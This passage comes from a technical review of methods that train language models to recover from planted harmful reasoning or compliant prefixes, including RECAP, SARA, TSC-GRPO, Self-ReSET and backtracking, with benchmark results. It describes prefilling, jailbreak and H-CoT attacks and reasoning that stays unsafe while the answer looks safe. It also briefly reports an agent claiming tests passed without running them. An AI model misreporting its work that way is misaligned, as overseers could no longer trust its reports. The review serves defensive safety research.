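where ε bounds the average improvement still available in the states that training visits, γ is the discount on later rewards, d\*(s) is how often the best policy would be in state s during the test, and d(s) is how often training is there. If attackers start the model from harmful prefixes that training never reaches, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

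Kakade and Langford also warn against starting only from the chosen states. A learner with limited capacity may do well from those states and badly from the normal start, so they suggest mixing both kinds of start.

RLHF researchers borrowed the idea of starting rollouts partway through existing text before anyone applied it to harmful prefixes. Chang and Zhan (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, restarted the model from states in the human preference data, which are informative because people liked that text. In GPT-4 evaluations, this gave better summaries and chat responses than PPO or DPO. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, started rollouts on very hard mathematics problems from the beginnings of correct solutions. Their model reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative. It also got better at solving problems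 from scratch, even when it had trained only with supplied beginnings. Both methods start from good states, so they don't give the model practice at recovering from bad ones.

### How RECAP works

RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) is the main method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, the Meta-led study that supplied the plain-RL and SFT baselines in the previous section. For a harmful request it works like this:

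1. Before training, another model, DSQwen-7B, writes five pieces of reasoning about the request. DSQwen-7B has weak safety training and often goes along with the request.
2. A safety classifier checks the five, and the team keeps one that it rates unsafe. If it rates none unsafe, they keep the one it considers least likely to be safe.
3. They cut this text to 500 words and place it at the start of the reasoning of the model in training.
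4. That model writes the rest of the reasoning and an answer, 16 times.
5. A reward model scores each final answer and ignores the reasoning.
6. DAPO updates the model, but only on the tokens after the prefix.

The prefix is off-policy, since DSQwen-7B wrote it and the model in training might never have written anything like it. The continuation is on-policy, since the current model sampled it. Step 6 separates the two with a mask. Without the mask, the high reward for a rollout that recovers could also make the unsafe prefix more probable. Most of this effect would cancel out, because all 16 rollouts share the same prefix and their advantages sum to zero.

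The team also used the method in reverse to prevent over-refusal. They fine-tuned DSQwen-7B until it refused too much, then used its reasoning about harmless requests as prefixes. The model in training had to abandon the needless refusal and help.

RECAP used the same starting models (DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B) and the same 5,000 training prompts as plain RL. It added prefixes to half of the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests and to none of the mathematics problems, so about one prompt in five had a prefix. The other half of the requests started normally, much as Kakade and Langford recommend.

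Supplying the prefix makes the training signal much stronger. In the toy model, the gradient for recovery after a supplied prefix is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of recovery, so it peaks at 0.25 when the model recovers half the time. Before training, DSLlama-8B answered 45% of StrongREJECT requests safely after planted harmful reasoning, which gives a gradient of 0.248. If the training prompts were similar, a typical group of 16 rollouts would have contained about seven safe answers and nine harmful ones. The method would do little for a model that recovered once in 1,000 tries, because all 16 rollouts would fail in nearly every group, and DAPO would discard those groups.

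### Results on planted and ordinary prompts

The table shows the scores after RECAP, with the gain over plain RL on the same prompts in brackets. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 99.7 (+2.9) | 99.0 (0) |
| StrongREJECT, harmful reasoning prefilled | 98.7 (+19.5) | 98.1 (+17.6) |
| WildJailbreak | 88.8 (+15.9) | 91.7 (+14.1) |
| Fortress | 86.8 (+18.0) | 80.2 (+12.3) |
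| XSTest, harmless requests | 91.9 (+13.9) | 96.8 (0) |
| Fortress, harmless requests | 91.8 (+9.0) | 97.6 (+2.6) |
| MATH500 | 83.6 (+1.4) | 90.0 (+1.2) |
| GSM8K | 93.7 (0) | 97.8 (+0.6) |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 (+3.3) | 86.7 (0) |

The RECAP models score about one point lower when harmful reasoning is planted, a difference of three of the 313 requests. DSQwen-1.5B wrote the prefixes in this test. The RECAP models had not trained on its text, although it belongs to the same family as DSQwen-7B. After a harmful prefix, RECAP produced 94% fewer failures than plain RL in the 8B model and 90% fewer in the 14B model.

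The jailbreak results are more surprising because nobody inserted harmful prefixes in those tests. Plain RL had shown no general ability to recover on these prompts, but RECAP seems to have taught a broader one. One Fortress prompt spelled out a banned gun part in circled letters. The plain-RL model decoded the letters and continued to look for suitable designs. The RECAP model also decoded them, but then wrote "But wait" and steered away from the request.

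RECAP did not make over-refusal worse. The RECAP models were slightly more helpful on harmless requests than the original models, whereas plain RL made the 8B model noticeably less helpful. Mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose a little. The largest gain, on AIME, was one problem out of 30.

The most useful run for the dispute over harmful prefixes used a third model, Qwen3-4B. Plain RL raised its StrongREJECT score only from 95.2 to 95.6, and its score after planted harmful reasoning from 76.7 to 80.2. Plain RL therefore removed 15% of the failures after a harmful prefix, compared with 62% in the two less safe models. RECAP raised both scores above 99.

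This is close to the clean test that the comparison of SFT and RL lacked. Plain RL taught a lot of recovery to models that often went wrong during training, and very little to a model that seldom did. RECAP worked in both cases. However, the paper reports untrained scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and describes the trained model only as Qwen3-4B. If the two differ, the comparison is invalid. This is also the only model in the comparison that seldom went wrong, and even it answered about one request in 20 harmfully, so plain RL had some failures to learn from.

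RL can therefore teach DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B to recover without supplied harmful prefixes. The results for all three models still fit a weaker view, that the safer a model is when training begins, the more it needs supplied prefixes to learn to recover.

### Which prefixes teach recovery

The team varied the prefixes in further runs on the 8B model, using only the safety prompts and prefilling only the harmful ones. The content of the prefix mattered most:

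| Prefixes in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| None | 97.4 | 82.4 | 63.4 | 92.0 |
| Safe reasoning | 71.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 | 96.6 |

Training with safe prefixes was far worse than training without prefixes. According to the team, the model earned its reward by following the good reasoning and never had to correct anything. DAPO's filter probably made this worse by dropping every group in which a safe prefix led to 16 safe answers.

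Setlur and colleagues found that correct prefixes helped their model, which seems to contradict this result. But their problems were so hard that nearly every rollout failed without help, and they chose prefixes long enough to give the model a reasonable chance. DSLlama-8B already answers many harmful requests safely, so it needs a harder start. In both cases, a prefix is useful when the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails after it.

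Recovery from planted reasoning required fewer prefixed examples than resistance to jailbreak prompts. When a quarter of the harmful prompts had a prefix, the score after planted reasoning rose from 87.5 to 95.2, but the WildJailbreak score didn't improve (67.2, against 69.2 for plain RL). The WildJailbreak score rose to 79.3 when half of the harmful prompts had a prefix and 85.8 when three quarters did, then fell to 80.4 when all of them did.

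The team attributes the fall at the end to the model never starting its own response to a harmful request during training, and so not learning how to begin safe reasoning. The scores support this only weakly, because that model still answered 98.7% of plain StrongREJECT requests safely, up from 57.8% before training. Since the judge read only final answers, the model may have begun badly and then recovered nearly every time. Practising from the middle of bad reasoning may also have taught it to begin well, as similar training did for Setlur and colleagues in mathematics. Prefilling more prompts did hurt performance on harmless requests, with the XSTest score falling from 96.0 when a quarter of the prompts were prefilled to 89.8 when all of them were.

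Longer training prefixes helped up to a point. The score after planted reasoning was 93.0 with 100-word prefixes and 98.4 with 500-word prefixes. The test prefixes were 200 words long, so the model trained on 100-word prefixes recovered from longer prefixes than it had trained on. At 700 words the score fell to 97.1 and XSTest fell from 91.2 to 86.8, perhaps because the model came to rely on the supplied text. Fortress rose to 86.5, its best score at any length.

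Small differences in these runs may be noise. The run with half of the prompts prefilled and the run with 500-word prefixes seem to share all their settings, yet they differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak. The drop from prefilling three quarters of prompts to prefilling all of them is only slightly larger. The 56-point gap between unsafe and safe prefixes is far too large to be noise.

### Recovery in the reasoning or in the answer

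Models trained with RECAP stayed largely safe in the team's stress tests. When all of their reasoning was replaced with harmful text, the models answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time. When an attacker told the 8B model to start over and planted the harmful reasoning again, for up to three rounds, its score fell from 98.7 to 97.4. It scored 17 to 27 points higher than plain RL on five other attacks that disguise the request or search for an adversarial string. Training Qwen3-4B on prefixes from a Llama model worked as well as training it on prefixes from DSQwen-7B.

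The team also measured where the RECAP model first showed self-reflection in the reasoning it wrote after a planted prefix. This happened in the first quarter of that reasoning 31% of the time and in the last quarter 12% of the time. A model that had only learned to spot where the planted text ended and its own began would react mostly at the start. With no planted prefix, the RECAP model showed self-reflection on 74% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 44% for the plain-RL model.

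In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, a separate group, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), trained their own RECAP models on 2,000 prompts and found much less change in the reasoning of one model. They measured how often the reasoning recognised the harm and used that to stop or change direction. In an 8B model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3, the rate of such reasoning rose only from 53.4% to 57.8%, although safe answers after planted reasoning rose from 87.9% to 99.4%. In DSQwen-14B, the rate of such reasoning rose from 32.9% to 70.9%.

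So RECAP can make the answer safe while leaving much of the reasoning unchanged. Its reward depends only on the answer, so a model can earn full reward by deciding afresh when it begins the answer. The result with fully replaced reasoning also suggests this. The model still recovers, since its response starts with a harmful prefix and ends safely. But if users can read the reasoning, harmful instructions there can help them as much as instructions in the answer.

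Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues call the mismatch deceptive safety alignment, and their method, SARA, changes the reward to reduce it. Half of the reward still depends on the answer. The other half is a safety rating of the reasoning multiplied by 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences and k is the number that come before the first one that recognises the harm and turns away from it. This factor is 0.75 if five of 20 sentences come before the turn, and zero if the model never turns away. On the Qwen3-based model, SARA raised the measure of safe reasoning from 57.8% to 75.1% and lowered the share of safe answers from 99.4% to 97.4%.

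Like RECAP, SARA prefills half of its training prompts. Trained without these prefixes, it still beat RECAP on the reasoning measure by 11.1 points in the 8B model and 22.7 in the 14B model. Adding them improved SARA's results further when reasoning was planted but made them somewhat worse on ordinary prompts. The starting state and the reward therefore seem to have separate effects.

### Penalising each harmful token

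RECAP teaches recovery to models that reason before they answer. *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces TSC-GRPO, which trains ordinary chat models from harmful starting states, with a reward that falls with every harmful token.

The method grew out of an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations at the end of each request to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. It was right more than 98% of the time. They then made the model begin its response with "Sure, here is" and applied the same probe to the later tokens, where its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the model's awareness of harmful intent fades as it writes a compliant opening, and that this is why it doesn't refuse later.

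The finding is real, but the conclusion goes too far. The probe was trained at one position, so its failure at others may mean that the model stores the information differently there. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at many depths and also found that harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart at the last generated token as the response went on. But at the turn-start tokens they inserted partway through, the two were separable again and became more so with depth, so the model had kept the information.

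TSC-GRPO itself depends on information about harmful intent surviving in the model's activations. In its first stage, the researchers freeze the model and train a new probe on several versions of each harmful request: the request alone and the request with a compliant opening, an adversarial string, or the first part of a harmful answer. The probe learns to give nearly the same output for all versions of a request and different outputs for different requests. No probe could do this if the activations after "Sure, here is" had lost the harmful intent.

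In the second stage, the model writes a group of continuations from one of these compromised starting points, and GRPO compares them. Some carry on with the harmful answer and some turn back. At each token, the method compares the probe's output with its output for the original request and penalizes the model by the amount their similarity exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 worked best. If the similarity during a harmful answer is 0.9, each token adds 0.7 to the penalty, so the total is 14 if the model breaks off after 20 tokens and 140 if it goes on for 200. A general reward model scores the quality of the text, so that the model doesn't avoid the penalty by writing nothing.

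A running penalty removes the problem Young identified, in which training stops once the harm is settled. Each further harmful token lowers the score, so the model benefits from stopping at any point. An early recovery should also score higher than a late one, a distinction that a judge of the final answer cannot make.

The penalty is supposed to drop to zero once the model refuses, but it is unclear why it would. The first stage trains the probe to recognise the harmful request whatever text comes after it, and the request is still in the context during a refusal. If the probe worked exactly as intended, it might keep penalising the model during the refusal, and the model would learn mainly to be brief.

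The success rate of prefilling attacks on AdvBench nonetheless fell to 0 for all four models, from 27.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 51.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 25.6% and 11.4% for two Qwen2.5 models. Attacks that work through the prompt were harder to stop. CodeChameleon, which hides the request in encrypted text, still succeeded about a quarter of the time on all four models.

The prefilling test was probably easy. The attack starts the model's answer with an opening like "Sure, here is" or with part of a harmful answer, and the models had trained on both kinds, though on requests from another benchmark. PSR, a rival defence based on self-reflection, also cut the rate to between 0 and 1.9% on the three models where the researchers compared it. Scores on mathematics, coding and factual questions changed little. None of these tests measured whether the models began to refuse harmless requests, a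 common side effect of training a model to break off harmful answers.

The experiments cannot separate the effect of the harmful starting points from that of the probe penalty. In the closest comparison, the researchers set the penalty's weight to zero, and the model became much more vulnerable to GCG. Training then used only the general quality reward, which does not specifically encourage refusal, so the result shows that harmful starting points do not help without some reward for safety. The researchers did not repeat this test with prefilling. They also report no run that combines the penalty with ordinary starting points, or harmful starting points with a standard safety reward.

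RECAP is in effect that last run on reasoning models, and a standard reward on the final answer was enough to teach them recovery. Those models already turned back from harmful reasoning about half the time before training. A standard reward would have far less to reinforce in a chat model that almost never breaks off a harmful answer.

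## Training on the model's own unsafe prefixes

RECAP's harmful prefixes come from models other than the one in training, and its developers see little disadvantage in that. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained on prefixes from DSQwen-7B and the other on prefixes from LLaMA-3.2-1B. The first scored 90.7 on WildJailbreak and 84.5 on Fortress, and the second scored 89.9 and 84.0. Both scored 99.7 after planted harmful reasoning. The paper concludes that a developer can generate harmful prefixes once and reuse them for models of any family.

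DAgger rests on the idea that a learner must train on the states it reaches itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to safety in *Self-ReSET*. They argue that a fixed set of prefixes covers only a narrow range of the mistakes a model can make, and that the model's own mistakes change during training.

RECAP's comparison can't settle whether a model's own prefixes work differently, because it shows only that prefixes from two sources other than Qwen3-4B worked equally well. There is some reason to expect a difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models predict the next token with much lower entropy when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. This may also make it harder for a model to recover from its own unsafe prefixes. But the entropy effect was essentially absent in models of about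 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at 70 billion, so experiments on small models may understate it.

### How Self-ReSET works

1. The model in training writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. Half of the training prompts are harmful requests and half are harmless.
2. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that reads text token by token, labels the reasoning up to each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. If two neighbouring tokens both get a label other than safe, the trace counts as a failure.
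3. The method cuts the failed trace at the first flagged token and stores the prompt with the reasoning up to that point.
4. The store is a first-in-first-out buffer with room for 256 prefixes. Once it is full, each new prefix pushes out the oldest.
5. Later rollouts start from the stored prefixes, 16 from each. When the buffer is empty, training goes back to ordinary prompts.
6. Another guard model scores the final answer. A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1, and so does a safe answer to a harmless request if it isn't a refusal. Everything else earns 0. DAPO then updates the model on the tokens it wrote after the prefix.

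Rollouts that start from the buffer never add new prefixes to it, which stops errors from feeding on themselves.

In one example, a jailbreak prompt asks for an Italian puzzle whose solution explains how to fool a breathalyser. Before Self-ReSET training, DSLlama-8B works out a method and gives it. After training, its reasoning describes the request as a bit concerning, then drifts into supposing that the user is a student curious about countermeasures. Later, it identifies the wording as a likely trick, and the model refuses.

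Cutting at the first unsafe point probably makes recovery easier to learn. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) had Qwen3-4B continue its own failed solutions to competition problems from ten evenly spaced points, 16 times from each. The model often reached the right answer from early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at later points and stayed low. After the drop, nearly every rollout in a group fails, so the model learns nothing from that group. RECAP cuts its prefixes at 500 words, regardless of where the reasoning turned unsafe.

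### What the buffer keeps

Ordinary on-policy RL discards a bad rollout after one update, which mostly teaches the model to avoid the unsafe opening. With the buffer, the model restarts from the unsafe prefix and makes 16 new attempts to recover. All 16 start from the same prefix, so their rewards differ only according to whether the model recovered.

The buffer can turn most of the training into recovery practice. An ordinary step produces 1,024 rollouts, about 512 of them on harmful requests. If half of those are unsafe, they fill the 256-prefix buffer, which supplies the next four steps if each prefix is used once. Four of every five steps would then train the model on recovery.

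Unlike DAgger, Self-ReSET keeps only the latest 256 states rather than all of them, and no expert marks the right continuation. As *Where RL Breaks* (2026) points out, on-policy RL learns how to continue from a failure state only through the few successful continuations it samples. The untrained Qwen3-8B gave a safe answer 7.5% of the time after 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning. At that rate, 71% of groups of 16 continuations contain at least one recovery, which is enough to learn from.

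### Results against RECAP

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained DSQwen-7B, DSLlama-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 prompts, with only plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks among them. They then tested the models on four sets of jailbreak prompts, using a judge that was not used in training. The table gives the average safety score over the four sets.

| Training | DSQwen-7B | DSLlama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
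| None | 47.1 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 77.4 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| RL (DAPO) | 74.9 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| RECAP | 78.3 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.9 |

Self-ReSET had the best score on all four sets for every model. The trained models answered at least 96% of the harmless XSTest requests. Their average scores held up on MATH500 and AIME 2024, though DSQwen-7B and Qwen3-8B fell by less than a point on AIME 2025.

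These results don't show that a model's own prefixes are better than borrowed ones. The team's RECAP prefixes came from DSQwen-7B, one of the three models, so RECAP also trained that model on its own mistakes, collected before training began. If the source of the prefixes were what mattered, RECAP should have come closest to Self-ReSET on DSQwen-7B. Instead it trailed by 12.4 points, compared with 3.3 on DSLlama-8B, where the prefixes came from another model. Self-ReSET's advantage more likely comes from collecting new prefixes throughout training, the choice of cutting point, or spending more of the training on recovery.

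The size of its lead over RECAP is also uncertain. RECAP's code was not yet public, so the team wrote their own version. In the original paper, RECAP beat plain RL on Qwen3-4B by about 10 points on both WildJailbreak and Fortress. The team's version, on Qwen3-8B, scored 2.6 points below plain RL on WildJailbreak and 0.2 below on Fortress. The models and judges differ, but the team's version may well have been weaker than the original.

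The team started each model's response with unsafe reasoning from WildJailbreak, at lengths from 50 tokens up to the whole trace. They describe the reasoning as the model's own, but the scores are consistent with one fixed set of prefixes per model (131, 123 and 106 prefixes), so each trained version probably continued from unsafe reasoning that the untrained model wrote. The table gives safety scores.

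| Training | DSQwen-7B, 50 tokens | DSQwen-7B, whole trace | DSLlama-8B, 50 tokens | DSLlama-8B, whole trace | Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | Qwen3-8B, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| RL (DAPO) | 31.3 | 11.5 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 56.6 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 | 14.5 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 60.4 | 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 39.7 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 87.7 | 81.1 |

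The paper describes Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across prefix lengths, which is true for Qwen3-8B, but DSQwen-7B's score falls by almost half from the shortest prefix to the longest. Plain RL, without stored prefixes, also improved Qwen3-8B's recovery a fair amount.

Training on a model's own unsafe prefixes also helped it resist unsafe reasoning written by another model. The H-CoT attack plants reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 in which the harmful purpose emerges so gradually that it is hard to spot. Without either training method, DSQwen-7B and DSLlama-8B failed every time. DSQwen-7B answered safely 2.0% of the time with RECAP and 23.5% with Self-ReSET, while DSLlama-8B did so 10.5% and 37.0% of the time. Even with Self-ReSET, the attack still succeeded in most cases.

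The team also claims better data efficiency, but tested this only against plain RL. Self-ReSET reached a higher safety score with fewer training prompts, and its main runs made three passes over the 3,000 prompts while the RL baselines made six. But each stored prefix also requires 16 rollouts, so using fewer prompts may not reduce computation by the same proportion.

### Own and borrowed mistakes in mathematics

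In mathematics, the equivalent of a well-aligned model is one that already solves nearly all its training problems. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of 7,500 problems 128 times. They picked the 2,147 problems that it got wrong between one and seven times and took one wrong answer to each. They cut each wrong answer at the point from which the model would still succeed about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there.

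Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RL reached 40.7% on the same problems and 44.0% on new problems that the model solved about half the time. The method doesn't need a carefully chosen cut, since cutting every wrong answer at its midpoint gave 44.3%.

In the recovery test, each model continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of one of its own wrong answers, on 131 problems. Accuracy fell for every model as the wrong prefix grew, but it fell more slowly throughout for the models trained on failure prefixes. The table shows accuracy (%) with no prefix and after 30% of a wrong or correct answer.

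| Training | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| RL on the nearly solved problems | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| RL on new, half-solved problems | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failure prefixes, chosen cut | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failure prefixes, cut at midpoint | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

RL on the nearly solved problems taught no recovery, as expected from the argument about rare harmful prefixes. More surprisingly, RL on the half-solved problems also taught none. That model failed about half of its rollouts at the start of training and became more accurate overall, yet it handled wrong prefixes slightly worse than the untrained model. In this experiment, the model learned to recover only when training started it from wrong prefixes. However, models trained this way gained less from correct prefixes. The safety equivalent would be a model that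 abandons harmless answers it has begun well.

In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence for training on another model's prefixes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to continue from wrong answers written by a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each problem, the method lengthens the prefix when Qwen recovers more than 75% of the time and shortens it when Qwen recovers less often. Average accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO. Prefixes from Qwen's own wrong answers, collected before training, gave only 40.7%, barely better than the 40.5% from random tokens.

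Over the first 1,200 steps, starting from its own mistakes lowered the model's accuracy by 14.9 points on average, compared with 6.9 points for the weak model's mistakes. By the last 200 of those steps, the order had reversed: its own old mistakes lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and the weak model's by 3.9.

This counts against the simple claim that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but the mistakes in this test came from an earlier version of the model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that 600 more steps on the old prefixes brought no further gain, while a new set from the improved model raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 45.0%. That gain is small, but it is consistent with a model learning more from its current mistakes than from old ones.

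*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that continually refreshes its prefixes. When six or seven of eight rollouts on a problem succeed, the method restarts the model from part of a failed one, and when only one or two succeed, it restarts from part of a successful one. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached its peak training score at step 110 with both kinds of restart, at step 186 without the failed prefixes and at step 211 with no restarts. Most of the speed-up therefore depended on restarting from failed rollouts.

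None of these experiments compares prefixes newly generated by the model with prefixes from another source under otherwise equal conditions. For the DAgger argument, there is good evidence that prefixes should be updated as the model changes, but much weaker evidence about whether the model itself should generate them.

### What the guard misses

In Self-ReSET, the guard decides which states count as unsafe. The paper tested it on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's unsafe labels, but the guard missed 904 unsafe pieces, roughly a third of all the unsafe pieces. If the missed pieces are mostly subtle, the buffer will contain mostly obvious failures.

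The 94.2% also depends heavily on the sample, in which nearly nine pieces in ten were unsafe. The other figures imply that only about 340 pieces were safe, and the guard wrongly flagged 104 of them, or about 30%. These were probably difficult cases, and the guard should flag ordinary safe reasoning far less often. But if a model's reasoning is almost always safe, false alarms would far outnumber real failures even at a low false-alarm rate.

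Wrongly flagging a harmless prefix as unsafe does limited damage, because if the model answers safely in all 16 rollouts from it, DAPO drops the group and only the compute is wasted. The reward is a bigger weakness because, like RECAP's, it scores only the final answer, which Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues found can leave the reasoning unsafe. The guard that scores the answers also comes from the same family as the one that finds the prefixes, so the two may make the same mistakes.

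A reward can also check what the model does straight after the prefix. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands, starting it just before steps where it had gone wrong, for instance by claiming that tests had passed when it had not run them. A rollout earned its reward only if it completed the task and a judge found no repeat of the mistake in the next five steps. After training, the agent repeated such mistakes 43% to 57% less often from starting points it had not trained on. Removing the judge lowered its score on a standard benchmark by 6.5 points, and starting every rollout from the beginning lowered it by 7.9 points.

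### When the model stops failing

Two of Self-ReSET's three starting models were poorly aligned. DSQwen-7B answered 40% of StrongREJECT requests safely and DSLlama-8B 51%. Qwen3-8B was the best aligned, at 95%, but it answered only 63% of HarmBench requests and between 49% and 65% of the jailbreak prompts safely, so it could still produce many unsafe prefixes, at least early in training. No result so far covers a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests from the start.

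For such a model, the buffer would be almost empty. Three passes over 3,000 prompts give 144,000 ordinary rollouts, half of them on harmful requests. If the model goes wrong in one of every 10,000 rollouts on harmful requests, it produces about seven unsafe prefixes, and the guard would catch four or five. With sixteen attempts from each, the model would get fewer than 100 rollouts of recovery practice. The rest of the training would be plain RL, because the method falls back on ordinary prompts. If the guard also wrongly flagged 1% of safe traces, about 1,440 false alarms would enter the buffer along with the four or five real failures.

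The mathematics experiments have the same limit. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues needed 960,000 answers to find their failures and had to leave out the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts. The problems they used had failure rates of roughly 1% to 5%, far above 1 in 10,000. The method of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues discards any problem on which all eight rollouts succeed.

A developer could refill the buffer by adding rewordings and jailbreaks to Self-ReSET's plain requests, but this would work only until the model learned to refuse those at the first word too. The developer could then use stored prefixes from a weaker model instead of falling back to ordinary prompts. In DenoiseRL, prefixes from a weaker model stayed difficult longest.

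## Having an expert supply the right continuation

A model that almost never breaks off a harmful answer learns almost nothing from reward, even when training supplies the harmful prefix. An expert can remove this obstacle by supplying the right continuation, which the model then copies even if it would rarely have written it. Developers apply this expert relabeling to language models either by writing refusals into harmful answers before training starts or by having a teacher model supply next-token probabilities at each point in the text the student writes.

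### Refusals written into harmful answers

Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the examples, the refusal follows the request directly. In the other half, it follows the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Training raises the probability of the refusal but not of the harmful tokens before it.

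They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such sets. To keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged, they mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers and gave these pairs 80% of the weight in the loss. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
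| 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test would probably not detect a new tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

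Just 256 examples were enough. Llama could already write refusals, so the training probably taught it only to start one in an unusual place. The model also did not need reinforcement learning to recover from short harmful prefixes.

The tests used prefixes of at most 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used much longer prefixes, a Gemma model with similar training refused only about half of the requests. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) adds that harmful continuations can remain among the model's likely alternatives after such training.

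### Taking the harmful text back

A late refusal leaves the harmful opening on the user's screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe. The software that runs the model then removes everything before the token from the output, so the user sees only the new answer. The model still has the removed text in its context while it writes that answer.

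The training data combined 1,367 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, with about nine times as many examples of general helpfulness. A safety classifier checked random beginnings of each unsafe answer until it flagged one as already unsafe. SFT then taught the model to follow that beginning with the reset token and the safe answer.

SFT alone had little effect. Llama-3-8B wrote the reset token on 0.2% of harmful requests and answered 4.8% unsafely, compared with 5.3% for a version trained without resets. After a round of DPO, it reset on 49.9% of the requests and answered 1.5% unsafely. The smaller Gemma-2-2B improved proportionally less, with its share of unsafe answers falling from 10.6% to 6.1%.

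How the DPO pairs were built probably explains the difference. With ordinary pairs, the model mostly learns the first word. Here the preferred and rejected answers share an unsafe beginning, which cancels out of the DPO loss, so the training signal falls where one answer resets and the other continues.

The DPO model resets too often. Without resets, Llama answered only about 5% of the requests unsafely, so most resets must have followed harmless text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues included pairs meant to discourage needless resets, but in those pairs an unsafe answer follows the reset. A model can learn to reject the unsafe answer without learning that the reset was unnecessary. The user waited about a second longer for the first useful word on harmful requests, but the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

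When the response was prefilled with an agreeable opening, attacks succeeded on 2.6% of requests, compared with 85.0% for Llama without resets. The model reset in 98.9% of the prefilled cases. GCG's success rate fell from 62.5% to 16.5%, and an attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21.0% of the time. These results apply only when the attacker can't directly change the reset token's probability, as on a hosted service. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can change it.

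Later versions remove less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to go back to any point in its answer and replace what follows, since deleting several pages because of one bad sentence is wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to state the type of violation and then how far to go back.

### Labelling the student's own text

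Examples written in advance cover only the harmful prefixes that someone collected. On-policy distillation is closer to DAgger because the student writes a response and a teacher model then supplies the label at every token of it. For a prompt x and a response y that the student sampled, the loss is

L = E[ Σₜ D( P_S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_T(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ],

where P_S and P_T are the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, D is the KL divergence, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. At each position, the loss measures how far the student's prediction is from what the teacher would predict after the same text. Training reduces that distance, and the student then samples new responses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, give exposure bias as a reason for working this way.

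The divergence above is called reverse KL because it weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL swaps P_S and P_T, so it weights each token by the teacher's probability. The choice matters a lot when the student almost never writes a refusal. Suppose the student in the toy model has reached a harmful prefix, where the teacher would refuse 90% of the time. The table gives the gradient for the log-odds of recovery.

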